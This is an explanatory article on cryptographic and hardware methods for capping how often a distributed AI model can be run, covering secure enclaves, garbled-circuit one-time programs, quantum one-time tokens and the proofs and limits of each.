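# Cryptographic and hardware schemes for limiting how often and how a powerful AI model can be used

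## What it means to limit the use of a model

Usage limits on an AI model are technical restrictions on how often, how heavily, for how long or for what purpose someone can run it. The model's owner is the party that controls it and sets the limits, usually the company that trained it. The holder is the party that physically possesses the model or the machine running it. Limiting use is fairly easy when one company is both, as when it runs its own model on its own servers, but hard when the owner and holder are different parties.

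A hospital might need to run a model inside its own building because it isn't allowed to send patient records out, while the model's owner is willing to sell it ten thousand runs but not an unlimited number. Cryptographers, chip designers and AI companies have published many schemes for enforcing such an agreement. Some are programs that work exactly once and come with mathematical proofs. Others, such as chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, exist mainly as designs.

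### Weights and inference

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Data passes through layers of connected nodes, loosely inspired by neurons, and each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output. A language model's inputs and outputs are made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts.

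The money buys a file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is a long download, but it fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Inference reads a model's weights without changing them, so the weights contain no record of how often they have been run. An owner could ship the weights with a program that counts runs and stops at a hundred, but anyone who can read the weights can run them just as well with other software.

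Encrypting a model's weights protects them only until someone runs the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that inference operations such as matrix multiplications need the actual values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but the two companies judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. For now, the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and much of this subject concerns who controls that place.

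Holding back some other piece of the software also does little to limit use. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft considered its outputs often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users who found substitute code online could use it without restriction. Shevlane explains that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can apply to a task. An owner who shares the weights therefore lets recipients use the model for any purpose.

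The owner of a published model cannot take it back. Hosting sites can delete the model, which stops casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded remain. The owner would be equally unable to recall a stolen model. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

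### Two usual arrangements and a third

The owner of a model usually lets other people use it either by keeping the weights on a server and answering requests over the internet, or by giving them the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, went from being available only through its developer, Moonshot, to having downloadable weights in about two weeks. Moonshot launched it in October 2026 on its Kimi website and through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the API cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that stage Moonshot could count every token and turn any customer away. By 5 November the weights were on the hosting site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026),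 and Moonshot could no longer count the tokens or block the access of people running their own copies.

Few people own the machines for this. According to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) for K3, which is the same size. But that limit depends on the holder's budget, which the owner doesn't control. Moonshot has also set limits through licence terms. Its licence for an earlier model, K2, required any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in its product. To enforce a clause like that, somebody has to notice the breach and lawyers have to pursue it.

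An owner who runs the model on a server can update safety filters, monitor usage, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down. It loses these abilities once the weights are out, as Zhang (2026) stresses in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The owner can also sort customers into tiers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, reports that OpenAI has six usage tiers, five of which require a customer to have paid set amounts, from $5 to $1,000.

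In *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, Gunn and Movassagh (2025), two researchers at Google Quantum AI, describe the choice between distributing software and keeping it on a server as a trade-off between usability and exclusivity. They write that distributed software is highly usable, but its owner cannot limit how many times people run it, even after obfuscating it (rewriting it so that its inner workings are hard to learn). Software on a server stays exclusive but is less usable, because the user must contact the server for every computation and the owner must be able to afford to run a reliable server.

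The loss of usability is a serious problem for some users. Some cannot legally send their data to anyone else's server, a problem that Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues (2018) raise in *MLCapsule*. Shevlane mentions self-driving cars, which cannot rely on having a connection.

Gunn and Movassagh consider the trade-off inescapable for ordinary information, because anyone can copy it. For the same reason, software alone cannot track how many times it has been used, so Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) built the programs in *One-Time Programs* around a small physical device.

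In the third arrangement, the holder runs the model under a limit that does not depend on the holder's good will. Enforcing that limit requires either something the holder cannot copy or tamper with or another party the holder must keep going back to. Gunn and Movassagh propose a quantum one-time token, a quantum state that permits one evaluation of a program and that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying. Hanzlik and colleagues built a prototype, MLCapsule, that runs the model on the user's own computer inside a sealed-off part of the processor. The model's owner sets a threshold at the start, a counter goes up with each run, and past the threshold the user gets an error message instead of an answer.

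Something close to this is already on the market. Google Cloud offers Gemini, Google's family of models, for use in customers' own data centres on Nvidia hardware, and one partner, Cirrascale, advertises an option to run it with no outside connection. The hardware lets the model's owner guard it against unauthorised access or tampering, according to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*. This kind of protection keeps the weights from being copied but does not by itself limit how much the customer uses them, though a usage limit would do little without it.

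### Four kinds of limit

An owner can limit several different things:

- A number of runs: a clinic buys 1,000 image classifications, and request 1,001 returns an error.
- An amount of computation: a chip performs a fixed number of operations under one licence and then stops until it receives another.
- A period of time: a licence key opens the software until the end of the year and not afterwards.
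- A permitted purpose: OpenAI let customers of its early model GPT-3 extract keywords from a text but not write spam.

Counting runs made sense for the image classifiers of 2018 because every run took about the same amount of work. It suits language models less well because their runs vary widely in size. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts around a million tokens at once, so the input to a single run can be a one-line question or several novels. At Moonshot's prices, the second input costs about ten thousand times as much as the first. The work per run varies even more with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This is presumably why sellers of language models charge by the token.

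A time limit does not cap how much a model is used. If the owner grants access for a month, the holder can run the model as much as their machines allow during that month. The limit also depends on a clock that the holder cannot set back.

Purpose is the hardest of the four to enforce, because the computation that writes a spam message looks like the computation that lists keywords. An owner who runs the model on a server can read the requests and block customers who break the rules. The owner can also limit what the service does. For example, the version of Google's facial recognition that Shevlane describes worked only on a fixed set of celebrities. When the model runs on the holder's own machine, no one monitors the requests, so the restriction has to be built into the model or the software around it. A holder who can alter the model can retrain it to remove the restriction. Shevlane therefore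 pairs what he calls use controls with controls on modifying and reproducing the model, and thinks use controls are of limited value without them.

### Keys, signatures, enclaves and attestation

Nearly every scheme uses some of the same four tools.

An encryption key is a number used to scramble data or make scrambled data readable again. In public-key encryption, keys come in pairs. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it.

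A digital signature also relies on a pair of keys. The signer computes it from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this signer signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Hanzlik and colleagues describe a version of MLCapsule that requires a new signature from the owner for each run. The user sends the owner a short fingerprint of the input, which the owner signs but cannot practically use to work out the input. The owner can then sell runs one at a time without seeing the data, but every run requires a connection to the owner.

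An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest, so that even the operating system cannot read its memory. The industry term for running programs in an enclave is confidential computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it in their clouds, where the cloud company is the holder and the model's owner is its customer.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running on it. The model's owner can use it to check remotely that an enclave contains the agreed program, including the counter, before giving it access to the weights.

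A valid signature on a licence is enough to verify who issued the licence and what it permits, but not whether someone has already used it.

### What to ask of a scheme

Five questions apply to every scheme: who counts the uses, whether anyone can reset the count, what resources the scheme requires, what the parties must trust, and what the owner loses if the scheme fails once.

When a model runs on its owner's server, the owner counts how often it is used. In MLCapsule, an enclave keeps the count on a computer that belongs to the user, who has a motive to undercount. A quantum one-time token needs no counter, because the holder uses up the token by measuring it.

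Counters on the holder's side are vulnerable to resetting. The MLCapsule prototype uses Intel's SGX, a processor feature that stores the enclave's saved state in encrypted form on the user's own disk. The user cannot read or forge that state, but SGX does not guarantee that the version it gets back is the latest one. A user could therefore return the system to an earlier saved state, which is called rollback. This would reset the counter and let the user exceed a limit of, for example, 1,000 runs. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to remedies by other researchers, including separate hardware counters.

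Overhead varies enormously between schemes. MLCapsule's was modest. One image classifier took 1,145 milliseconds per run instead of 736, and a smaller one took a little over twice its normal time. Both classifiers are tiny next to a current language model, so these figures do not carry over. Apart from any expense or slowdown, a scheme that needs the owner's approval for each run also gives up the offline use that made the third arrangement attractive.

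With an enclave, the owner no longer has to trust the holder but, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, does have to trust that the hardware reports the running code correctly and that the private key behind its signatures has not leaked. Cryptographic schemes rest on other assumptions, such as that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The holder's main worry is that the owner's program might send out the holder's data, so Hanzlik and colleagues let users inspect the enclave's code.

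The damage from a single failure depends on whether readable weights leak. If only a counter fails, the holder gets some extra runs, and the owner may be able to repair the counter. If the weights leak, the holder permanently has unlimited use of that model, as does anyone the holder gives them to. Hanzlik and colleagues saw this risk while writing the MLCapsule paper, when other researchers published an attack that compromised SGX as a whole. The paper advises against using the generation of hardware on which its own prototype ran.

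## Proofs about one-time programs: why software alone cannot count its uses

MLCapsule's counter was only as secure as the Intel processor it ran on. Goldwasser and colleagues asked how little hardware a usage limit needs. They studied one-time programs, which the holder can run on a single input of their choice and which reveal nothing beyond the output. They found that some hardware is unavoidable, but that a device simple enough to throw away after use can turn any ordinary program into a one-time program.

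### The copying argument

Suppose an owner sends out a program that is meant to run only once and consists only of software. The holder can save a copy before running it. During the run, the program may delete its own key, set a flag or raise a counter, but those changes affect only the copy that ran. The holder can then run the saved copy on a different input, and it will work as the first copy did because every bit is the same as before the first run.

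Better programming does not help, because the saved copy preserves the counter's starting value even if the owner encrypts the counter, scatters it through the code or obfuscates the whole program. In a blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2022) gives the everyday example of wiping the computer and reinstalling the software. Cryptographers call this a reset attack. The rollback that threatened MLCapsule's counter is the same attack on a single saved file.

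That leaves the two remedies already mentioned, an owner who takes part in every run or an object that the holder cannot copy. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted the owner to be able to hand over the program and take no further part, so they needed the uncopyable object.

### What "reveals nothing else" means

The holder has the program on their own machine and can study it, change it or run pieces of it separately. A useful definition has to cover all of that, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

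Goldwasser and colleagues define one-time programs by comparing an attacker with a simulator. The attacker has the program and can do anything with its software. The simulator is an algorithm that doesn't have the program and can only ask a black box for the output of the program's function, f, on one input x of its choice. The program is one-time if for every efficient attacker there is an efficient simulator whose results are indistinguishable from the attacker's, even to someone who already knows f. This means an efficient attacker can learn no more from the program than from a single query to the black box.

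The simulator also receives the computation's running time and memory use, so a one-time program may reveal both.

The definition limits the program to one use by giving the simulator only one query. If an attacker could get both f(3) and f(7) out of the program, the simulator would have to produce both too, which it cannot do with one query unless one answer reveals the other. For a k-time program, which the holder can run on at most k inputs, the simulator gets k queries.

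### A memory that gives up one of two secrets

The device they chose is called a one-time memory. The owner loads it with two keys, k0 and k1, and it has one tamper-proof bit that starts at 0. The holder chooses a key by sending a 0 or a 1. The memory checks that its bit is still 0, changes the bit to 1 and returns the chosen key. After that it returns only an error. The bit changes before the key comes out, presumably so that the holder cannot get a second key by interrupting the device.

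The device never reads the unchosen key and leaves it in place instead of erasing it. Erasing the key would mean handling it, and chips leak information about the data they handle, for example through their power consumption. Attackers have used such side channels to break devices whose designs seemed secure.

The security of the device rests on two assumptions:

- Memory that the device never reads does not leak. Memory that it does read may leak immediately.
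- The holder cannot change the tamper-proof bit, though they may read it.

These demands are modest. A leak of the chosen key does not harm the owner, since the holder was about to receive it anyway. But no theorem can establish that a particular physical chip meets them, and someone who read the untouched memory would have both keys.

A more obvious candidate was a shielded processor, which decrypts a program and runs it where nobody can look inside. Inventors had proposed such processors around 1980, and Goldwasser and colleagues concede that adding a counter to one would easily produce one-time programs. They rejected it as far too complicated. Experts are more likely to be able to check a simple device against every physical attack, and a full processor is very complex. It also uses its secret key at every step of the computation, so if each step can leak something about the data it touches,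 the key leaks and the program is no longer protected.

Their third objection to a shielded processor was its cost, which is less convincing now that Intel has put something close to one into ordinary computers. Their worry about leaks has held up much better. Green, writing fourteen years later, mentions how often researchers have broken Intel's SGX as a reason to keep the trusted part small.

### Garbling one AND gate

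Garbled circuits, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, make it possible to build a working program from boxes that each hold two keys. A garbled circuit is an encrypted computation that someone can evaluate on one input if they hold one key for each input bit.

The owner first rewrites the program as a circuit of logic gates, most of which take two bits and return one. An AND gate returns 1 if both input bits are 1, and otherwise returns 0. Teaching slides from UT Austin show the method by garbling a single AND gate.

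The gate has two input wires, x and y, and one output wire, z. For each wire, the owner picks two random keys, called labels, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. The six labels are X0, X1, Y0, Y1, Z0 and Z1. A label is typically 128 random bits, and nothing in it shows which value it represents.

The owner then writes out the four cases of the gate and, in each case, encrypts the correct output label under the two matching input labels.

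| x | y | x AND y | What the owner sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Z0, encrypted under X0 and Y0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Z0, encrypted under X0 and Y1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Z0, encrypted under X1 and Y0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Z1, encrypted under X1 and Y1 |

The holder receives only the last column, with its rows shuffled. Say the holder wants the answer for x = 1 and y = 0 and has the labels X1 and Y0. They try this pair on all four rows. Three attempts fail, and with suitable encryption the holder can recognise these failures. The remaining row decrypts to Z0.

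In a larger circuit, Z0 would be an input label for the next gate. The holder would evaluate each gate this way without knowing which bits the intermediate labels represent, then use a short list from the owner to translate the final labels into ordinary bits. The four encrypted rows would have looked the same to the holder if the gate had been an OR gate.

The holder must get X1 and Y0 without getting X0 or Y1, since all four labels together would decrypt every row. In Yao's setting, the two parties are in contact and use oblivious transfer, an exchange of messages that gives the receiver one of two secrets without the sender learning which. One-time memories replace this exchange. The owner loads X0 and X1 into one memory and Y0 and Y1 into another, then sends both with the encrypted table. The holder enters 1 into the first memory and 0 into the second, and gets X1 and Y0.

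The holder can still copy the table, but every copy gives the same answer because the holder has labels for only one input.

The holder's own machine does all the real computing, and the number of memories depends on the length of the input, not the program. A prompt of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would need 24,000 memories, whose labels would total less than a megabyte. Green points out that a single USB device could contain thousands of memories.

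### A gap in the proof

In *A Proof of Security of Yao's Protocol for Two-Party Computation*, Lindell and Pinkas (2006) published what they believed was the first explicit security proof of Yao's method, two decades after it was introduced. Proofs of this kind assume that the holder's input does not depend on the garbled circuit. But the holder of a one-time program has the circuit from the start and can study it before choosing any input. They can also use one one-time memory and look at the label it returns before choosing the next bit.

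Goldwasser and colleagues saw the difficulty. The simulator has to hand the attacker a fake circuit, with some output already built into it, before anyone knows which input the attacker will choose. Their remedy was to mask the output. Each memory also contains a random bit, which comes out whichever key the holder asks for. With two memories containing the bits r1 and r2, the garbled AND gate computes

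w = (x AND y) XOR r1 XOR r2

where XOR returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The holder cannot remove the mask before using both memories, and by then the input is settled. The simulator can therefore wait, spend its one query at the last moment and pick the final mask bit so that the fake circuit appears to give the right answer.

Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway (2012), in *Adaptively Secure Garbling with Applications to One-Time Programs and Secure Outsourcing*, found that the 2008 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the simulator works under the stated assumption. They also found a garbling method that meets the usual standard but yields a program that is not one-time when used in the 2008 construction. Goldwasser and colleagues had assumed only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is about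 the mildest assumption in cryptography. Within weeks of hearing about the gap, they revised their claim to rely on a stronger version of that assumption.

Bellare and colleagues did not regard the gap as a major problem, and they repaired the result under the original assumption. Their repair requires the memories to store at least as much data as the whole garbled program, which undermines the appeal of using a tiny device. They also have a version with small memories, but its proof treats a hash function as if it were perfectly random.

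In *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens*, Goyal, Ishai and colleagues (2010) had already constructed one-time programs whose security does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing beyond the one permitted output. Their memories are also simpler, each holding two bits instead of two long keys.

In *Adaptive Garbled Circuits and Garbled RAM from Non-Programmable Random Oracles*, Barnum, Heath and colleagues (2026) proved that several standard garbling methods are secure, without any changes, when the holder chooses the input after seeing the circuit. They too treat a hash function as perfectly random, but their form of this assumption is weaker and more widely accepted. Their proof covers a holder who picks the entire input at once. A holder who uses the memories one by one has more freedom, and Bellare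 and colleagues handle this case by splitting the labels into shares that are useless until the holder has collected all of them. The 2008 claim therefore stands, with stronger support than it had at the time.

### From one run to k runs

Green notes that an owner can allow k runs by sending k one-time programs that compute the same function. *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* (Almashaqbeh, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) points out that garbling gives no protection once somebody knows both labels of a single wire. Each run therefore needs its own garbled circuit, with new labels and a separate set of memories.

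Nothing carries over from one copy to the next. If the program were a chatbot, a follow-up question would use up another copy, and the holder would have to enter the earlier conversation again as part of the new input.

### Suggested uses

Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a software vendor giving out a preview version that works only a few times. Trial software often relies on the computer's clock or a connection to the vendor, and a determined user may be able to remove the part that enforces the limit. A k-time program needs neither a clock nor a connection and has no separate counter to remove, and the vendor never sees what the customer does with it.

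Another of their examples limits what the programs can be used for as well as how many times. Alice is going on holiday for September 2008 and wants her assistant Bob to sign and decrypt her email, but only email dated that month. She leaves him a stack of one-time programs that check the date first. Bob cannot extract her key or remove the check, so he cannot sign or decrypt her October email. The same approach could hold an AI model to an approved purpose if somebody could write that purpose as a test for the program to apply, but an intention to write spam is much harder to test for than a date.

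They also propose electronic coins that nobody can spend twice, and subway tickets. Each ticket would let a passenger prove to a turnstile, exactly once, that a certain large number is the product of two primes, without learning the primes. A passenger who could get in twice on one ticket could also work out the primes, which is supposed to be infeasible.

The suggestion to release an AI model in this way appears to come from Almashaqbeh and colleagues. At the start of their paper on storing secrets in proteins, they imagine releasing "a well-trained ML model" that recipients can run only a limited number of times. This might prevent overuse, "mission-creep" or reverse engineering. The remark is a single sentence of motivation, and the two applications they construct are a password-protected vault and a somewhat relaxed kind of k-time program.

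A reader later brought up the paper in a comment on *Crypto-fed Computation*, an online forum post about chips that would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys to keep working, and called the post's idea exactly one of the proposed uses of k-time programs. This is slightly inaccurate, because the chips would limit total computation, whatever the program, while a k-time program limits how many times one particular program can run.

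### The size of the program

The size of the garbled program depends on how many steps the computation takes, rather than on the length of the code. A ten-line loop that runs a million times becomes a million copies of the gates inside it. The owner also has to plan for the longest computation that any permitted input could require, which for a language model means the longest allowed prompt and answer. The model uses its weights again for every token it writes, so the circuit needs new gates for every token, and a k-time program needs k such circuits. Barnum and colleagues also cover garbled RAM, a variant that handles branching and memory lookups better, but its size still grows with the number of steps.

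A program protected by a shielded processor with a counter is hardly larger than the original. Owners must therefore choose between simple hardware with an enormous program and complicated hardware with a small one.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that escaping this choice would have been a breakthrough in 2008. A small one-time program on simple hardware would have let two parties compute something together while exchanging far fewer bits than the computation has steps, which nobody then knew how to do. A year later, Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which made such exchanges possible. That reason for pessimism no longer holds, though computing on encrypted data requires heavy computation.

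### When k answers are enough to copy the program

A limit of k runs does not protect a function that can be reconstructed from k answers. The proof still holds in this case because the simulator also gets k answers, so anything an attacker can work out from them is not a leak under the definition.

The AND gate is one of 16 possible functions from two bits to one bit. One answer rules out half of them, and the answers for all four inputs leave only one, so a four-time program for an AND gate lets its user learn the whole function. Similarly, if a company wants to protect a pricing formula of the form price = a × quantity + b, two answers for different quantities reveal a and b. The customer can then write their own version and use it forever, even though the memories worked perfectly and no label leaked.

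Every scheme that counts uses has this limit, even a server with a perfect counter, because the holder learns from the answers, whatever produced them. Goyal and colleagues similarly observe that devices that keep no count are useless against a receiver with the resources to learn their contents.

Limiting the number of runs can still protect a function that would be easy to learn with unlimited queries. In one of Green's examples, a program releases a document if the user enters the right four-digit PIN. Without a limit, anyone can try all 10,000 possibilities. With one run, a guesser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and with ten runs, 1 in 1,000. The limit works because an honest user needs very few runs, while a thief needs thousands. It cannot protect a function if honest users need as many runs as someone trying to copy it.

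It is hard to say in general where a trained model falls. A few thousand answers of a few kilobytes each contain far too little information to determine the 1.56 terabytes of weights in Kimi K3. But someone copying the model may not need its weights if they can train another model on the answers (distillation) until it does the few tasks they care about. Runs of a language model also vary so much in size that the number of runs is a poor measure of how much they reveal about the model.

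### Harmful answers and harmful programs

The proof does not depend on what the answers contain. The holder always gets at least one answer to a question of their choice, and that answer is ordinary data that they can copy and share. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, a program that runs only once can still enable it. A low limit is more effective against misuse that requires many answers, such as sending a different scam message to each of a million people.

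The holder has reason to be careful as well, because a one-time program hides its workings from the person who runs it. Almashaqbeh and colleagues warn that their general construction guarantees that the holder has received some fixed program, but not what kind of program it is. Goyal and colleagues protect the holder against a dishonest sender, as long as the holder knows part of what the program is supposed to do. Their example is a poker program that must not be able to rig the cards. Green is concerned about ransomware that uses a one-time program to release the victim's files after payment. It would not need to contact its author's servers, so the authorities would find it harder to shut down.

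## Proofs about quantum one-time tokens

The copying argument works because anyone can duplicate ordinary bits, but the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any procedure for copying an unknown quantum state. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Measuring a superposition gives one ordinary result and usually destroys the rest of the information.

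A program stored in a quantum state might therefore replace the tamper-proof device that Goldwasser and colleagues needed. Physics would prevent the holder from copying the program before running it, and reading the answer would use the program up. This works only for programs whose answers are hard to predict, and the general proofs also assume a form of obfuscation that no real software provides.

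### The impossibility result for deterministic programs

*Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2013) showed that, without special hardware, no quantum state can limit a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, to one use. The proof relies on the facts that every step of a quantum computation except measurement is reversible, and that measuring something whose result is certain does not disturb it. If the program computes squares and the holder enters 3, the output is certain to be 9, so reading it changes nothing. The holder can then reverse the computation to restore the program, and run it again on 7.

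Broadbent and colleagues also ruled out one-time versions of nearly all randomised programs under the strict definition, in which a simulator gets a single query to a black box. Someone who can check answers could run the program, measure only whether the answer is correct, and reverse the computation. Because the answer is certain to be correct, the check leaves the program intact, and it can be repeated on another input. A simulator with one query cannot imitate this unless one query reveals the whole function. Later researchers therefore had to loosen the definition as well as restrict themselves to randomised programs.

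A holder who tries to reverse a computation on noisy quantum hardware will not get the original state back, as Stambler (2025) points out in *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC0 Adversaries*. Reversing an AI model's computation would also require running the entire model on a quantum computer, which is far beyond any existing machine. Most of the proofs below still allow the attacker a full-scale quantum computer, because a security proof that holds only until hardware improves is worth much less.

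### Gunn and Movassagh's construction

A randomised program takes the user's input x and a random string r that the user does not choose. Language models usually work this way, since they sample each token from calculated probabilities. Gunn and Movassagh combine a quantum state that can authenticate one input, an obfuscated classical program that checks the authentication, and a hash function that supplies r.

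The quantum state comes from a scheme by Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath for signing a single message. The owner secretly picks a set A of bit strings that is closed under XOR. In a toy version with four bits, A could be

0000, 1000, 0100, 1100

Each such set has a partner, made up of the strings that share an even number of 1s with every member of A. Here the partner set is

0000, 0010, 0001, 0011

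The quantum one-time token is an equal superposition of the members of A. Measuring it in the standard way gives a random member of A, while measuring it in another way, called the Hadamard basis, gives a random member of the partner set. The holder can make only one of these measurements, because measuring destroys the superposition. The holder authenticates the input 0 by measuring in the standard way and the input 1 by measuring in the Hadamard basis. The result is the tag, z. The string 0000 belongs to both sets, so it does not count as a valid tag.

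Anyone could guess a tag in the toy version, but with 256-bit strings, each set contains 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a random guess succeeds about once in 2^128 attempts. Ben-David and Sattath proved that someone with one copy of the state cannot produce two different valid tags without an exponential number of attempts. For longer inputs, the owner supplies one such state for each bit.

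The classical program contains the model and the secret description of the sets. Given an input x and a tag z, it works as follows:

1. It checks that z is a valid tag for x, and returns only a rejection if it is not.
2. It computes r = H(x, z), where H is a hash function.
3. It runs the model on x with the random string r and returns the answer.

The owner obfuscates this program so that the holder can run it but cannot read the weights, find the secret sets or remove the check. In the toy version, a user who wants the answer to input 1 measures the state in the Hadamard basis, gets a string such as 0011, and enters (1, 0011) into the program on an ordinary computer.

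The quantum one-time token does not depend on the model. A program that flips coins and a model with 2.8 trillion weights need the same token, although a longer prompt needs a larger one. Only the obfuscated program grows with the model, because it has to contain the whole model. An honest user only has to store the quantum state and measure it. Gunn and Movassagh think that even a small, noisy device, too weak to outperform a classical computer at anything, could plausibly protect a large program.

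The hash in step 2 ties the answer to the tag. If r came from somewhere else, the holder could read the answer without learning anything about z, and the quantum state would stay intact. Gupte and colleagues use that insecure version as a warm-up in their slides on a nearly identical construction, which they developed independently. With the hash, each tag gives its own random string and so, usually, its own answer. Reading a sufficiently unpredictable answer then has the same effect on the state as measuring the tag.

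An earlier version of Gunn and Movassagh's paper mistakenly required only that nobody could authenticate two different inputs. This left open the possibility that someone could produce two tags for the same input, and so get two different answers to the same question. An anonymous conference reviewer noticed the mistake, and the current version rules out authenticating two different inputs or producing two tags for the same one.

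### The min-entropy condition

The security theorem requires the model's output to have high min-entropy for every possible input. If the likeliest output has probability p, the min-entropy is

τ = −log2(p)

A fair coin has a min-entropy of 1 bit. An output whose likeliest value comes up once in 1,024 runs has 10 bits.

The central lemma compares measuring only the program's output with measuring the input and tag as well. An attacker who queries the program q times can tell the two cases apart with an advantage of at most O(q³ · 2^−τ), where O means "up to a constant factor". Suppose τ is 128 and the attacker makes 2^30 queries, about a billion. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 2^90 · 2^−128 = 2^−38, or about 1 in 275 billion. If τ is 90 or less, the bound for the same number of queries is 1 or more, so it gives no guarantee.

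These are illustrative figures for a language model:

| Request | Probability of the likeliest answer | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt, with the randomness switched off | 1 | 0 bits |
| A yes-or-no question the model answers "yes" 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| A yes-or-no question with evenly split answers | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A 128-token story in which no token ever has a probability above 0.5 | at most 2^−128 | at least 128 bits |

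A model run without randomness is deterministic, so the impossibility result applies to it directly. Yes-or-no questions cause nearly the same problem, because two possible answers have at most one bit of min-entropy. The condition covers every input, so a model that can write stories still fails it if the user can also ask whether 7 is prime. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary chatbot, even though Gunn and Movassagh present generative AI as a main application.

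### Predictable parts of unpredictable answers

Adding a long random string to every answer would not fix this, even though it could raise the min-entropy as high as the owner liked. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why with a function whose outputs each have a fixed part and a random part. The fixed part is a secret number a on input 0, and a key that reveals the entire function on input a. The min-entropy is high for every input, but a holder can run the program on 0, measure only the fixed part, whose value is certain, and then run the program again on a to get the key.

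This doesn't contradict Gunn and Movassagh's theorem, because they define security by a game in which a referee measures the whole output, while a real holder can choose to measure only part of it. They write that they do not regard their definition as the final word.

Quantum one-time tokens do not protect every part of a language model's long answers. If the model always begins its reply to some question with "Yes" and then continues unpredictably, a token holder with a large enough quantum computer could read the "Yes" without using up the token.

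### Counting what the holder has learned

Gupte and colleagues respond by redefining what counts as one use. In the strict definition, the simulator's black box answers one query and then shuts down. Their definition, called the single effective query, allows any number of queries, but the box keeps a private record of the input the attacker currently has information about. While that record exists, the box does not answer queries about any other input. If the attacker reverses the computation and so gives up the information, the record disappears and the box can again answer a query about any input.

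The attacker can therefore never have information about two inputs at once, provided that getting the information leaves a lasting record. Gupte and colleagues prove that their construction meets this definition for every randomised classical function, assuming ideal obfuscation. But reading the output of a deterministic function never leaves such a record, so the box answers every query, and the program counts as secure even though its use is unlimited.

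The definition is meaningful only for functions with two properties. Their outputs must depend heavily on the random string, so that reading one leaves a record, and it must be infeasible to work out a second output from the first. A truly random function with a huge range of outputs has both properties, and Gupte and colleagues prove that anyone has only a negligible chance of getting two input-output pairs from it. Suitable digital signature schemes also qualify, so an owner could let an assistant sign exactly one document. Whether a large language model qualifies depends on what people ask it, and the paper mentions such models only as a possible future application.

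Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that no single method can turn every program into a one-time version that reveals no more than any other one-time version of it. The proof assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve a certain problem about telling random processes apart.

The argument concerns programs that take one bit and sample from one of two random processes, depending on the bit. If the processes are practically identical, drawing one sample in advance and handing it over gives an extremely safe one-time version of the program. If they are very different, that sample would be wrong for one of the inputs. A best-possible method would have to match the safe version when the processes are practically identical, but could not when they are very different. An efficient test on the method's output would then distinguish the two cases,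 which is assumed to be hard.

They then narrowed the comparison to "testable" programs, whose holders can check whether the quantum state is back in its original condition. The existing constructions all have testable versions, because their own validity checks can perform this test. Single-effective-query security is the best achievable for testable programs. A scheme with stronger security has to prevent the holder from testing the state.

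Quantum one-time tokens can offer only limited protection. From one testable program, a holder can estimate how often chosen output bits are 0 on each of many chosen inputs. These estimates would not help anyone forge signatures. But a company that uses a language model to sort a thousand loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" may want little more than an estimate of how often the model would approve each one, and in principle it could get all thousand estimates from a single token.

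### Quantum versions of the one-time memory

One-time memories can limit even deterministic programs to a single run, because garbled circuits built on them do not need unpredictable outputs. Stambler makes such memories from qubits, assuming that the attacker's quantum hardware is limited.

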